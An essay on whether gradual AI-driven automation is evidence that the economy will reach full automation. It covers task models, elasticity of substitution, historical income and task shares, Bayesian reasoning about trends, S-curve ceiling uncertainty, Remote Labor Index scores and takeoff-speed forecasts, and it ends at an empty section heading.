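# Whether gradual AI-driven economic change is evidence about where it ends

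## The question and the economics behind it

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines, usually one task at a time, and it has gone on for centuries. A combine harvester now does the work of dozens of farm workers who once threshed grain by hand. Robots took over spot-welding and spray-painting in car plants, software took over much clerical work, and artificial intelligence (AI) now writes code that programmers used to write.

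Many people hold some version of the view that because machines take over a few more tasks from people every year, they will eventually do all of them. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect "the automation of virtually all human jobs" in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for the company Mechanize, but they don't rely on the trend alone. They argue that a machine that needs no human beside it will outcompete a human with a better tool, because a thousand such machines can clean a thousand rooms at once, and that any country refusing the technology would soon fall behind. Without these arguments, the conclusion rests only on an inference from gradual change so far to an extreme outcome, and forecasters disagree about how much that inference is worth.

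The endpoint is the extreme state a process would reach if it ran to completion, such as an economy in which machines do every task. An intermediate state is any stage between today's economy and the endpoint. The question is how much seeing an economy pass through intermediate states should raise our confidence that it will reach the endpoint. This is separate from whether full automation will happen. An engineer might be sure of it on technical grounds and think the economic trend adds no evidence, while a sceptic might doubt it and still accept that the trend is some evidence for it.

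### Resemblance, direction and arrival

People who say that the economy is "heading for full automation" may mean that it already resembles a fully automated economy, that it is moving towards one, or that it will become one. None of these claims implies either of the others. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950, and that the share rose for decades afterwards. So the economy of 1950 was moving towards full automation without much resembling it. An economy where the share stayed at 95 percent for a century would closely resemble full automation without moving towards it. And a single, sufficiently general invention could, in principle, fully automate an economy that was far from full automation and not visibly approaching it.

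A trend toward an endpoint may never reach it, though it is easy to assume otherwise without noticing. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Economic Forces, examines this for the share of income that goes to owners of capital. As machines become plentiful, firms pay less for each additional one. Savers keep financing new machines only while the return, after wear and obsolescence, exceeds the roughly 3 to 5 percent a year they want in exchange for waiting. If AI makes machines better substitutes for workers, the return falls more slowly as machines accumulate, and capital's share of income rises, perhaps from 30 percent to 70 percent. For the share to reach 100 percent this way, the return must stay above the savers' threshold forever, however many machines there are. The essay's other route to 100 percent is for machines and workers to become perfectly interchangeable.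 Capital's share can therefore rise under much weaker assumptions than it would need to reach 100 percent.

An economy can also move towards an endpoint forever without reaching it, as in asymptotic automation. If the share of tasks that people do halves every decade, it falls from 20 percent to 10, then 5, then 2.5. The economy eventually resembles a fully automated one as closely as anyone likes, but people always do some of the tasks.

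### What each measure would read at full automation

Full automation means that machines can do every task needed for production, and do it more cheaply than people can. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. He separates what this knowledge makes possible from what is worth doing. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and the human equivalent at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for each of billions of people. On that hardware, even a perfect method for copying human work could reproduce the work of less than a thousandth of humanity, so machines would be able to do any task but too scarce to do most of them.

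Economists track automation through several measures, and theory gives some of them a much clearer endpoint value than others.

| Measure | What it counts | Value at full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | Share of production tasks that machines do | 100 percent |
| Capital share | Fraction of national income going to owners of machines, buildings and other capital | Rises towards 100 percent |
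| Labour share | Fraction of national income going to workers as wages, salaries and benefits | Falls towards zero |
| Wages | Pay per hour of work, after inflation | Not settled: higher or lower than today |
| Employment | Fraction of adults in paid work | Not settled: need not be zero |
| Growth rate | Yearly increase in output | Probably far above the historical 2 to 3 percent |

The prediction for the labour share is the firmest after the one for the task count. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, illustrates it with the extreme case in which machines and workers are perfect substitutes. Output is then the sum of what machines produce and what people produce. Owners can reinvest output in more machines but not in more people, so the human part becomes an ever smaller fraction of the total. This takes time. If labour's share is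 50 percent on the day that machines master the last task, it drops to about 9 percent once the machines' contribution has grown tenfold.

Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of output shrinks toward zero. For example, 60 percent of an output of 100 is 60, while 5 percent of an output of 2,000 is 100. In Restrepo's model, wages settle at or below the cost of the computing power needed to replicate the worker, but total wages end up no lower than before the technology arrived. He reasons that a group of workers could always separate from the wider economy and produce as they used to, so the wider economy must pay them at least what they would earn on their own. This holds if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Trammell and Korinek are less sure, because if robots improve fast enough, investors may move money from the tools that make workers productive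 into robots, and wages can fall. Land and other natural resources in fixed supply further complicate the answer.

People could also keep working under full automation. In Restrepo's account, some would do the same jobs as machines, because each hour of human work frees computing power for other uses. Others would do work that the economy can grow without, such as live performance or hospitality. Employment could therefore stay well above zero, so the employment rate is a poor measure of how close full automation is.

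The models disagree about growth. Trammell and Korinek find that when machines can build machines, growth is rapid and exponential even if the machines never improve. If they do improve, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which economists call explosive growth. In Restrepo's model, growth is faster but not explosive. Output grows at the same rate as computing power, or at a constant multiple of that rate if machines also do the science. Much of the disagreement arises because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas Trammell and Korinek let the economy reinvest its output in more machines.

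### The task model and sigma

Most of this work rests on the task model. *Automation* (Restrepo 2023), a survey of the field, introduces it with the example of making a car. A person or a machine has to design the car, procure the parts, assemble them and weld them. For each task, the firm uses whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine. Automation happens when the firm switches from a worker to a machine, which can be because the machine got better or because the worker got more expensive.

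In symbols, and close to the version that Jones and Tonetti use, total output Y combines the quantities Yᵢ of all the tasks:

Y = ( Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1)), where Yᵢ = aᵢKᵢ + bᵢLᵢ

Here αᵢ is the weight of task i, Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour the firm devotes to it, and aᵢ and bᵢ measure how good machines and people are at it. The plus sign in the second expression makes machines and people perfect substitutes within a single task, so a weld counts the same whether a machine or a person makes it. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), determines how well one task makes up for another.

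In a hypothetical shirt factory, machines weave cloth and people sew it, and the two tasks are equally weighted. At first, one unit of each task gives one unit of output. Then the looms improve a hundredfold while the sewing stays the same.

If sigma is 0.5, output rises from 1 to 1.98, and even infinitely productive looms would raise it only to 2. Abundant cloth helps a little because tailors can save time by cutting wastefully, but the cloth still has to be sewn. Sewing is a weak link, an essential task whose slowness limits total output. Every task is essential when sigma is below 1, and at 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti adopt, the ceiling falls to about 1.35. No task is essential when sigma is above 1. If it is 2, the looms that raised output to 1.98 raise it to about 30 instead, and there is no ceiling, because cloth substitutes so well for sewing that the factory could do without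 the tailors.

Sigma also determines how income is divided. At the start, the factory's income splits evenly between looms and tailors. After the hundredfold improvement, the looms' share rises to 91 percent if sigma is 2, but falls to 1 percent if sigma is 0.5, because cloth has become so cheap that nearly all the value lies in the sewing. In both cases machines still do one of the two tasks, so the capital share can move close to 0 or 100 percent without any change in the number of automated tasks.

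Economists seldom observe sigma between tasks directly, so whether it is above or below one in the real economy has to be inferred from estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. That aggregate number has to be at least as large as the task-level sigma, because firms facing higher wages can also hand whole tasks over to machines. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that argues for a mean of 0.3 and recent studies that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, get 0.92 for the United States and note published values as high as 1.5. A sigma of 0.3 is therefore a defensible choice, but the value isn't settled.

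The history of computers supports the same conclusion. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously over the period. This matches the shirt factory example with sigma below one, where the number of looms grows but their owners receive a smaller share of the income.

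### American business from 1950 to 2023

Jones and Tonetti's figures for the American private business sector put the task count and the income shares side by side.

| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital share | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |
| Labour share | 65% | 67% | 67% | 58% |

Between 1950 and 2000, the share of tasks that were automated rose more than halfway from its 1950 level to 100%, while the capital share, the other measure of progress toward full automation, fell slightly. Both measures then rose by nine percentage points between 2000 and 2023, so someone who looked only at data from 2000 onward would have thought that they moved together.

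Automation has continued without any sign in the growth rate that an endpoint is approaching. Trammell and Korinek point to two regularities that economists have relied on since Nicholas Kaldor described them in 1957: a roughly constant long-run growth rate of output per person and a roughly constant labour share.

The capital share stayed flat for so long because two effects offset each other. When machines take over another task, income shifts from workers to the owners of machines. When machines improve at tasks they already do, those tasks get cheaper and, with sigma below one, the owners' share shrinks, as it did in the shirt factory. Jones and Tonetti estimate the size of these effects by supposing that no more tasks were automated after 1950 but machines kept improving at their actual pace, at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In that case, the capital share in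 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent. The capital share can therefore hold steady during a great deal of automation, and in their model it would eventually fall to zero if people kept even a few essential tasks forever.

The income shares come from official statistics, but the task shares are estimates from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but used Deep Research, OpenAI's research tool, instead. They asked it to list essential tasks that people could in principle perform (100 of them in the prompt they reproduce, for motor vehicles) and to estimate how far firms had automated each task in a series of years. They then averaged the answers with equal weights. In a January 2026 draft, they called this the key "weak link" in their results, and the March version, which supplies the numbers above, is still labelled "preliminary".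 Some of their findings depend heavily on these estimates. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between the progress of machines and that of people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The divergence between the task count and the capital share is more robust than that. If automation proceeds at half the pace throughout, starting from the same 33 percent, the automated share of tasks still rises to about 57 percent by 2000, while the capital share falls by two percentage points.

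A less obvious limitation is that the task list is fixed. The motor-vehicle prompt covers only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today, so computer repair is not listed as a separate task. Jones and Tonetti treat innovations as new procedures for old tasks, such as using a satellite-guided tractor to till soil, and they concede that a model with genuinely new products and tasks would be worth exploring. The fixed list may do little harm to growth accounting, but it matters more for a tally of automated work, because it includes tasks that machines have taken over since 1950 and omits new human work that has appeared since then. The 81 percent covers only old tasks, and the share of everything people and machines do today could well be lower.

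Wages add one more disagreement. Autor and Kausik start from the identity that the average wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share. If automation lowers the share but raises output per hour by more, wages rise. They estimate that the decline in the American labour share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The estimate assumes competitive markets, and they accept that if the share fell because firms gained market power, the fall would have lowered wages instead. If they are right, the same change that moved the economy towards the endpoint on one measure also raised wages, which most people would not expect as an economy approaches the end of human work.

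Saying that an economy is close to full automation means nothing unless the speaker specifies the measure. Three people who agree on all the facts can reach different conclusions about the United States. One uses the task count and places it four fifths of the way to full automation, another uses the capital share and places it two fifths of the way, and a third sees no change in the growth rate. Wages and employment cannot be used to measure the distance, because theory does not determine what their values would be at full automation.

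## When a trend is evidence about where it ends

A forecaster who has watched her chosen measure move towards its endpoint value still has to decide how strong the movement is as evidence. An observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable when the first is true than when the second is true. The likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, measures the strength of this support. She updates by multiplying her prior odds by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, she has no reason to change her mind, however striking the observation is.

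Some made-up numbers illustrate this. Suppose she gives full automation a 30 percent chance and a permanent stall, in which machines stop taking over tasks at some level short of 100 percent, the other 70 percent. Her odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. She then sees decades of rising automation. If this trend has a probability of 0.8 under full automation and 0.6 under a stall, the ratio is 1.33, her odds rise to 0.57, and her probability of full automation rises to about 36 percent. If the trend has a probability of only 0.1 under a stall, the ratio is 8 and her probability rises to about 77 percent. The trend is equally likely under full automation in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how likely it is in an economy that will stall.

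This second probability is easy to forget when someone takes the economy's resemblance to an early stage of full automation as support for full automation. An economy that will stop for good at automating 95 percent of tasks also has to pass through 50 and 80 percent, and some growth models with very different endpoints have nearly the same early path.

An observation can even fit a hypothesis perfectly and still be evidence against it. The statistician I. J. Good gave an example in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (1967). Imagine two worlds, each with a million birds that aren't crows. One also has a hundred crows, all black. The other has a thousand black crows and one white one. Someone picks a bird at random, and it is a black crow. This fits the hypothesis that all crows are black, but it is about ten times as probable in the world with the white crow, so it is evidence that some crows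 aren't black. Automation could work the same way. Suppose AI will either learn all kinds of work slowly and evenly, or master routine office work quickly and never manage the rest. Rapid automation of offices would then be evidence against eventual full automation, even though it would make the economy look more like a fully automated one.

The strength of the evidence also depends on where the forecaster expects a stall. If automation doesn't reverse, it can't stall at a level the economy has already passed. Suppose, again for illustration, that she spreads her 70 percent probability of a stall evenly over every level from 0 to 100 percent of tasks. Once machines do 90 percent of tasks, only a tenth of those stalls are still possible, and her probability of full automation has risen from 30 to 81 percent. But suppose she thinks people will keep doing the last few tasks, so she puts 60 of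 her 70 points on stalls above 95 percent and the other 10 on stalls below 90 percent. Then the same progress raises her probability of full automation to only 33 percent.

### Why growth rates are easier to estimate than ceilings

Full automation and a permanent stall differ in their ceiling, the level at which automation stops increasing, and the ceiling is the hardest thing to estimate from a trend. Direction is the easiest, since a few clear rises usually settle it. Estimating speed takes more data. Predicting when full automation will arrive requires an estimate of the speed, an assumption about how the speed will change, and a ceiling high enough for full automation to be possible.

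Many growing things follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as they approach a limit. The usual model is the logistic curve:

f′ = r f (1 − f/K)

f is the current level, f′ is how fast it is rising, r is the growth rate and K is the ceiling. While f is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential, whatever the ceiling is. For example, if two processes have the same r but ceilings of 50 and 100, their brackets at a level of 2.5 are 0.95 and 0.975. Their speeds then differ by less than 3 percent, which ordinary measurement noise would hide. At a level of 25, the brackets are 0.5 and 0.75, and the second process grows one and a half times as fast as the first. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the forecaster's early task as detecting a slight shift from one exponential curve to another.

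Late data have the opposite weakness, because points near the plateau of a logistic curve carry little information about the growth rate. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), early and middle data were enough to estimate the growth rate and the starting size, and they gave a tighter estimate than the same amount of data spread over the whole curve.

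Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the errors by simulation. They fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to artificial data, varying the noise and how much of the curve the data covered. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives a typical case, in which the data cover about half the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10 percent. The ceiling is then uncertain by 20 percent either way, at 95 percent confidence. So if a forecaster fits a curve to half-finished automation and gets a ceiling of 80 percent of tasks, the true ceiling could be anywhere from 64 to 96 percent. The uncertainty is greater when the data cover less than half the curve. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, notes that some researchers trust no estimate of a ceiling made before the midpoint.

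To use these rules of thumb, a forecaster has to know whether the data cover half the curve, which requires already knowing the ceiling. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020) avoids this problem by using regional outbreaks in China that had already ended, and finds that the error depends on which part of the curve the data have reached. Nobody can run this check on automation, because it hasn't ended.

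The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis, who says he fitted two or three logistic curves a day for 22 years, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisy data make this worse. He compensates by weighting the data in several ways and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later, an error within the range his simulations had led him to expect. A fitted plateau well short of full automation is therefore weak evidence that automation will stall, and a steep early rise is also weak evidence that it won't.

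### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index shows how much reasonable extrapolations can differ for AI today. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, built it from 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and 3D models of jewellery. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

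When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the test in late October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. The highest published score is now 41.3 percent, which the AI company Anthropic lists for its newest model in *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic announced the model on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the best score rose 38.8 percentage points in a little over 12 months.

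If the index rises in a straight line, it gains 3.1 points a month and reaches 90 percent in about 16 months. But the same line passes 100 percent a few months later, which is impossible. Forecasters can avoid this by extrapolating the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate, which has no upper limit. If the log-odds rise in a straight line, the index reaches 90 percent in about 10 months.

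This second method assumes a ceiling of 100 percent, because a straight line in log-odds is a logistic curve with that ceiling. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 60 percent also passes exactly through the two scores, with a growth rate of 0.32 a month instead of 0.27, but it never reaches 90 percent.

| Curve through both scores | February 2027 | May 2027 | Reaches 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
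| Straight line | 51% | 60% | February 2028 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 percent | 61% | 78% | August 2027 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 60 percent | 51% | 56% | Never |

If the growth rate can take any value, every ceiling above 41.3 percent fits the two scores perfectly, so the likelihood ratio between any two such ceilings is 1. Later scores will be more useful. A score of 75 percent in May 2027 would rule out the lower ceiling, and a score of 56 percent would be strong evidence against a smooth climb to 100 percent.

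The scores in between don't help much. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent "under eight months" after the index came out. A logistic curve can pass through all three scores, but its ceiling depends heavily on the exact date of the middle one. If Fable 5's score came 7 months after the launch, the ceiling is about 70 percent. At 7.5 months it is about 106 percent, and at 7.9 months about 240 percent, both impossible for a share of projects.

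Even the speed is less certain than it looks from two precise percentages. A score of 2.5 percent on 240 projects means six successes. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the agent's true success rate could have been from about 1 to 5 percent, and the log-odds forecast for reaching 90 percent could range from under 8 months to over 12.

The test conditions changed too. Scale Labs originally capped spending at $30 per project. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also allowed up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent that criticises the work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. Some of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent must therefore come from better equipment and bigger budgets rather than better models. More than half of the total rise then came with a single release. In Anthropic's comparison, the next best model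 scores 21.3 percent, and a straight line ending there would have about half the slope.

At least the direction of the trend is clear. If agents' true success rate were still 2.5 percent, the chance of one completing 41 percent of the projects would be practically zero.

Even if the index reaches 90 percent, the economy's ceiling would still be uncertain, because the index covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. It excludes physical labour, direct contact with clients and projects whose results take a long time to evaluate. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't imply that AI can do all the work of a digital profession.

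In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, describes trying to get AI agents to do three of his own tasks: rebuilding an interactive economic model, writing an article and publishing it. They failed at all three. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do all three by around early 2029, but he didn't expect to lose his job then, because he would move on to whatever AI still did badly. For example, if AI learned to prepare better podcast questions than he could, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

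A forecaster who agrees with Ho should think a score of 90 percent is quite probable even if people permanently keep much of the work. Her likelihood ratio for that score would be well above 1 only if she also thought the skills it measures carry over to the work the index leaves out.

### Indicators that share a cause

Suppose a forecaster with one weak indicator looks for others and ends up with five, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33. If they are independent, she can multiply the ratios to get 4.2, which raises a prior of 30 percent to 64 percent. But if one cause drives all five, so that they always rise together, the last four add nothing and she should stay at 36 percent. To check for independence, she can suppose that the economy is heading for a stall and ask whether a rise in the first indicator would make a rise in the second less surprising. If so, she has to use the second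 indicator's probability given the first, and the combined ratio will usually be smaller than the product.

AI benchmarks are far from independent in this sense. Anthropic's comparison covers 14 of them, in fields from coding to robotics and protein design, and the newest generation of its model beats the previous one on all 14. This is good evidence that the upgrade was broad, which counts against the view that AI will stall outside a few specialities. But one upgrade caused all 14 increases, so anyone who counted them as 14 separate signs of approaching full automation would be far too confident.

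Indicators can share errors as well as causes. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and tuned it on four earlier models until its overall pass rate matched the humans' rate of about 3 percent. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, against 6.25 percent for the human evaluators, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, against 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, a kind of task AI agents are bad at.

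The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. If the index had relied on it, the trend would have had the right direction but been much too steep. Two benchmarks with similar judges could also agree closely because both are wrong in the same way.

A second indicator adds more evidence if it could easily have failed to rise with the first, so a good set of indicators would include adoption and income shares as well as test scores. According to Epoch AI, by February 2026 AI had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, but its economic effects were still muted. Measures of finished work can also lag behind measures of general ability. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, using the standards they apply to human work, and the leading models averaged 65 percent.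 In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with the two models that top Epoch's index of general capabilities, and neither met the standard for an employee. Because some of these measures can rise while others don't, a rise in all of them would be stronger evidence than another round of record scores on similar tests.

### What background knowledge adds

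If the scores fit a ceiling of 60 percent as well as a ceiling of 100, a forecaster who prefers one of them needs a reason from outside the data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how general this problem is in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to mean green if examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. Since the observations fit both, we must have some other reason to expect green. Goodman's answer was that people have a long history of making predictions with "green" and none of making them with "grue".

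Forecasters face more ordinary versions of this problem. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its running total since the company began. The forecasts differed dramatically, although both used the same sales. He favoured the running total because he believed that Microsoft was filling a niche that was perhaps half full. Someone who expected the company to last indefinitely should have chosen the quarterly figures. The choice depended on a belief about what kind of company Microsoft was, which better curve-fitting software couldn't have supplied.

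The most useful background knowledge is a mechanism that explains what drives the growth and what would stop it. Modis trusts a logistic forecast only if something is multiplying and has a limited niche to fill. For automation, the niche is the set of tasks that machines will ever do more cheaply than people. Forecasters disagree about the size of that niche, and the logistic model gives them no way to calculate it.

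A theory of which tasks are hard for AI would help. One candidate is that tasks are harder for AI the longer they take a person, which works reasonably well in coding. If this were true of all remote work, a forecaster could sort the remaining projects by length and estimate when AI would manage the longest. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index and found that success rates didn't fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. As of mid-2026, AI still couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but it finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Without a better way to rank projects by difficulty, nobody can say whether the ones AI still fails are slightly harder than the ones it completes or different in kind.

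Physical limits are stronger evidence about where a trend ends, though they settle less than one might expect. People have completed every project on the index, so no law of nature forbids it. A ceiling of 60 percent would have to come from something else, such as the way companies train AI or the cost of running it. Limits on resources may do more to delay automation than to cap it. Restrepo's estimate that existing computers could reproduce less than a thousandth of humanity's work is a strong reason to doubt that full automation is imminent, but a much weaker reason to expect a permanent stall, because the stock of computers is growing.

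Similar past cases can show roughly how often an outcome occurs. AI has quickly reached the human level on one benchmark after another, including GDPval, so a permanent ceiling of 60 percent on the Remote Labor Index would be unusual. Hong and colleagues explain why that record is a poor guide to the wider economy. Benchmark designers often aim at the limits of earlier AI rather than at human performance, they tend to pick tasks that are easy to grade, and AI companies sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems because it uses human evaluators and keeps most of its projects private. The past cases are therefore stronger evidence of a high ceiling for the index than for automation as a whole.

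Past data are also a guide only to conditions like those that produced them. Marketers used to ask Modis what would happen to his sales forecasts if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He would ask how often that had happened in the period his data covered. The answer was always "many times", so the curve already allowed for such launches. A nuclear war, however, would have been a valid reason to doubt it. The Remote Labor Index has just over a year of data. In that time, companies released better models every few months and testers raised their budgets. The data include no year in which either stopped, so a forecast based on them already assumes more of both.

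## The case for inferring the endpoint from gradual change

The argument for reading the endpoint off a trend is more than extrapolation. It goes roughly like this:

1. An economy on its way to full automation passes through intermediate states that last long enough to notice.
2. Those states change things that statisticians measure, such as growth, employment and income shares.
3. Whatever pushed the economy through one state goes on to push it through the next.
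4. Measured changes are therefore evidence that the economy will reach the endpoint, and their absence is evidence that the endpoint isn't near.

The two halves of the conclusion depend on different assumptions. If visible changes always come before full automation, then an economy without them isn't close to full automation, whatever drives the process. But visible changes show where the economy will end up only if the forces behind them persist.

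### Fast growth before explosive growth

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turns the idea of intermediate states into a forecast that the economy will double over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, quotes a fuller version that refers to world output and adds an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

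At 3 percent growth, output doubles about every 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one requires 100 percent. Christiano expects the four-year doubling to come first because weaker AI comes before stronger AI. He thinks that by the time anyone builds a system that could double output in a year, companies will have used its predecessors to transform much of the economy. If he is right, early growth is informative, because a world still growing at 3 percent has yet to go through the four-year doubling.

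Taken literally, the forecast could come true with less warning than it seems to imply, because an economy also doubles in four years if it grows 3 percent a year for three years and then 90 percent in the fourth.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, gives a worked example of how much warning to expect. In the example, AI and people are perfect substitutes, AI's output triples every year, and human output stays at 100.

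| Time | AI output | Total output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before AI matches people | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.8% |
| 3 years before | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 years before | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 1 year before | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| AI matches people | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 year after | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output grows by a factor of 1.98 in the four years before AI matches people, and a little ordinary growth in human output brings the factor above 2, so Christiano's forecast comes true. But three years before that point, AI adds only 2.4 percentage points to growth. An economist could mistake that for a good year, and the signs become unmistakable only about two years before AI matches people.

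The forecast fails if AI's output grows fivefold a year instead. The first one-year doubling of total output then starts when AI produces only a third as much as people do. Over the previous four years, total output rises by about half, even with ordinary growth of 3 percent a year.

Christiano acknowledges that many people in AI safety reject the forecast. Some expect growth to stay near its usual rate until a single system becomes powerful enough to remake the world in days, so nobody would record a year of 20 percent growth. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* adds that AI could take events past a point of no return well before output accelerates.

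Defenders of Christiano's view can reply that useful intermediate systems already exist. AI agents now complete about two fifths of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, so AI didn't jump from useless to all-powerful. But his view also requires those systems to raise output substantially before much stronger ones replace them, and so far they haven't.

### Whether statistics pick up the early stages

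The economist Robin Hanson starts from the same premise in *Automation: So Far, Business As Usual*. He argues that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, so a coming revolution in automation should already show in job data. He and Keller Scholl looked for it in 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. The average level of automation hadn't changed significantly, nor had the job features that best predicted it. Changes in a job's automation didn't predict changes in its pay or employment either.

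This could be a failure of measurement. Hanson and Scholl concede that the experts' standards may have drifted and that, if so, automation may have increased greatly. Someone who takes spreadsheets and email for granted might rate an office job in 2019 as no more automated than its 1999 equivalent. Jones and Tonetti's estimates apply one standard to all years, and they show the automated share of tasks still rising after 2000. So an economy can pass through a stage that doesn't show up in one reasonable measure of automation.

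One remedy is to look where the effects should be largest. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment across all ages has grown by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0 percent in the least exposed. These young workers were 7.4 percent of the sample. Even if all of them had worked in the most exposed occupations, a 3.8 percent annual decline would have lowered total employment by less than 0.3 percent a year, which is easy to miss in a national statistic.

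The change is easier to see in the narrower measure, but its cause is harder to establish. The lab cites Lambert and Schindler, who attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work, and Humlum and Vestergaard, who find the same age pattern in Denmark but no connection with whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI. The lab's own data offer one clue that AI is the cause. Young people's employment did worse in occupations where users hand whole tasks to AI, but showed no clear relationship with how much users work alongside it.

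### Steps that cause the next step

Several steps in one direction don't show that a single force produced them. Lawyers face a similar problem with slippery slope arguments, in which people oppose a mild policy because they fear a harsher one will follow. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh asks how adopting the first policy could make the second more likely.

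One of Volokh's examples is a city that puts cameras on street lamps to deter crime and soon erases the recordings. Later, someone proposes keeping the recordings and adding face recognition. Because the city has already paid for the cameras, the second policy is much cheaper, and more people will vote for it. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope. Other slopes change attitudes, when people who live with a policy come to think it must be acceptable. Others shift political power, when the first decision strengthens a group that wants the second. Some work because each step is too small for anyone to fight over.

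We can tell a slope from a mere sequence by asking whether blocking the first step would have made the second less likely. Cancelling the cameras would have made face recognition much more expensive. But if a city adopts cameras one year and electronic parking permits the next because all electronics are getting cheaper, cancelling the cameras would hardly delay the permits.

An earlier step in automation may help cause a later one or merely precede it. A hospital that digitises its records to automate billing also makes it cheaper to automate scheduling, so the first step helps cause the second. But when an insurer automates its claims and an unrelated law firm automates its contract searches a year later, both may simply be responding to cheaper AI.

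A forecaster can use either kind of connection between past and future steps, but each has different limits. The hospital's records make it cheaper to automate tasks that depend on records, but do little to help automate lifting patients out of bed. The shared cause behind the changes at the insurer and the law firm lasts only while AI keeps getting cheaper or better, and applies only to work that AI can do. If the past steps came from unrelated inventions, they are even weaker evidence about the next step.

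A sceptic can accept that every step so far had a cause but argue that each cause will run out well before full automation. The best reply is to find a cause that isn't tied to any particular task, and saving is a plausible one. Automation raises profits, owners invest some of the profits in more machines, and more plentiful machines make it worthwhile to automate other tasks. This process could spread automation from one industry to the next, but it could also stall, for instance if some task needed to make the machines is hard to automate.

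### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

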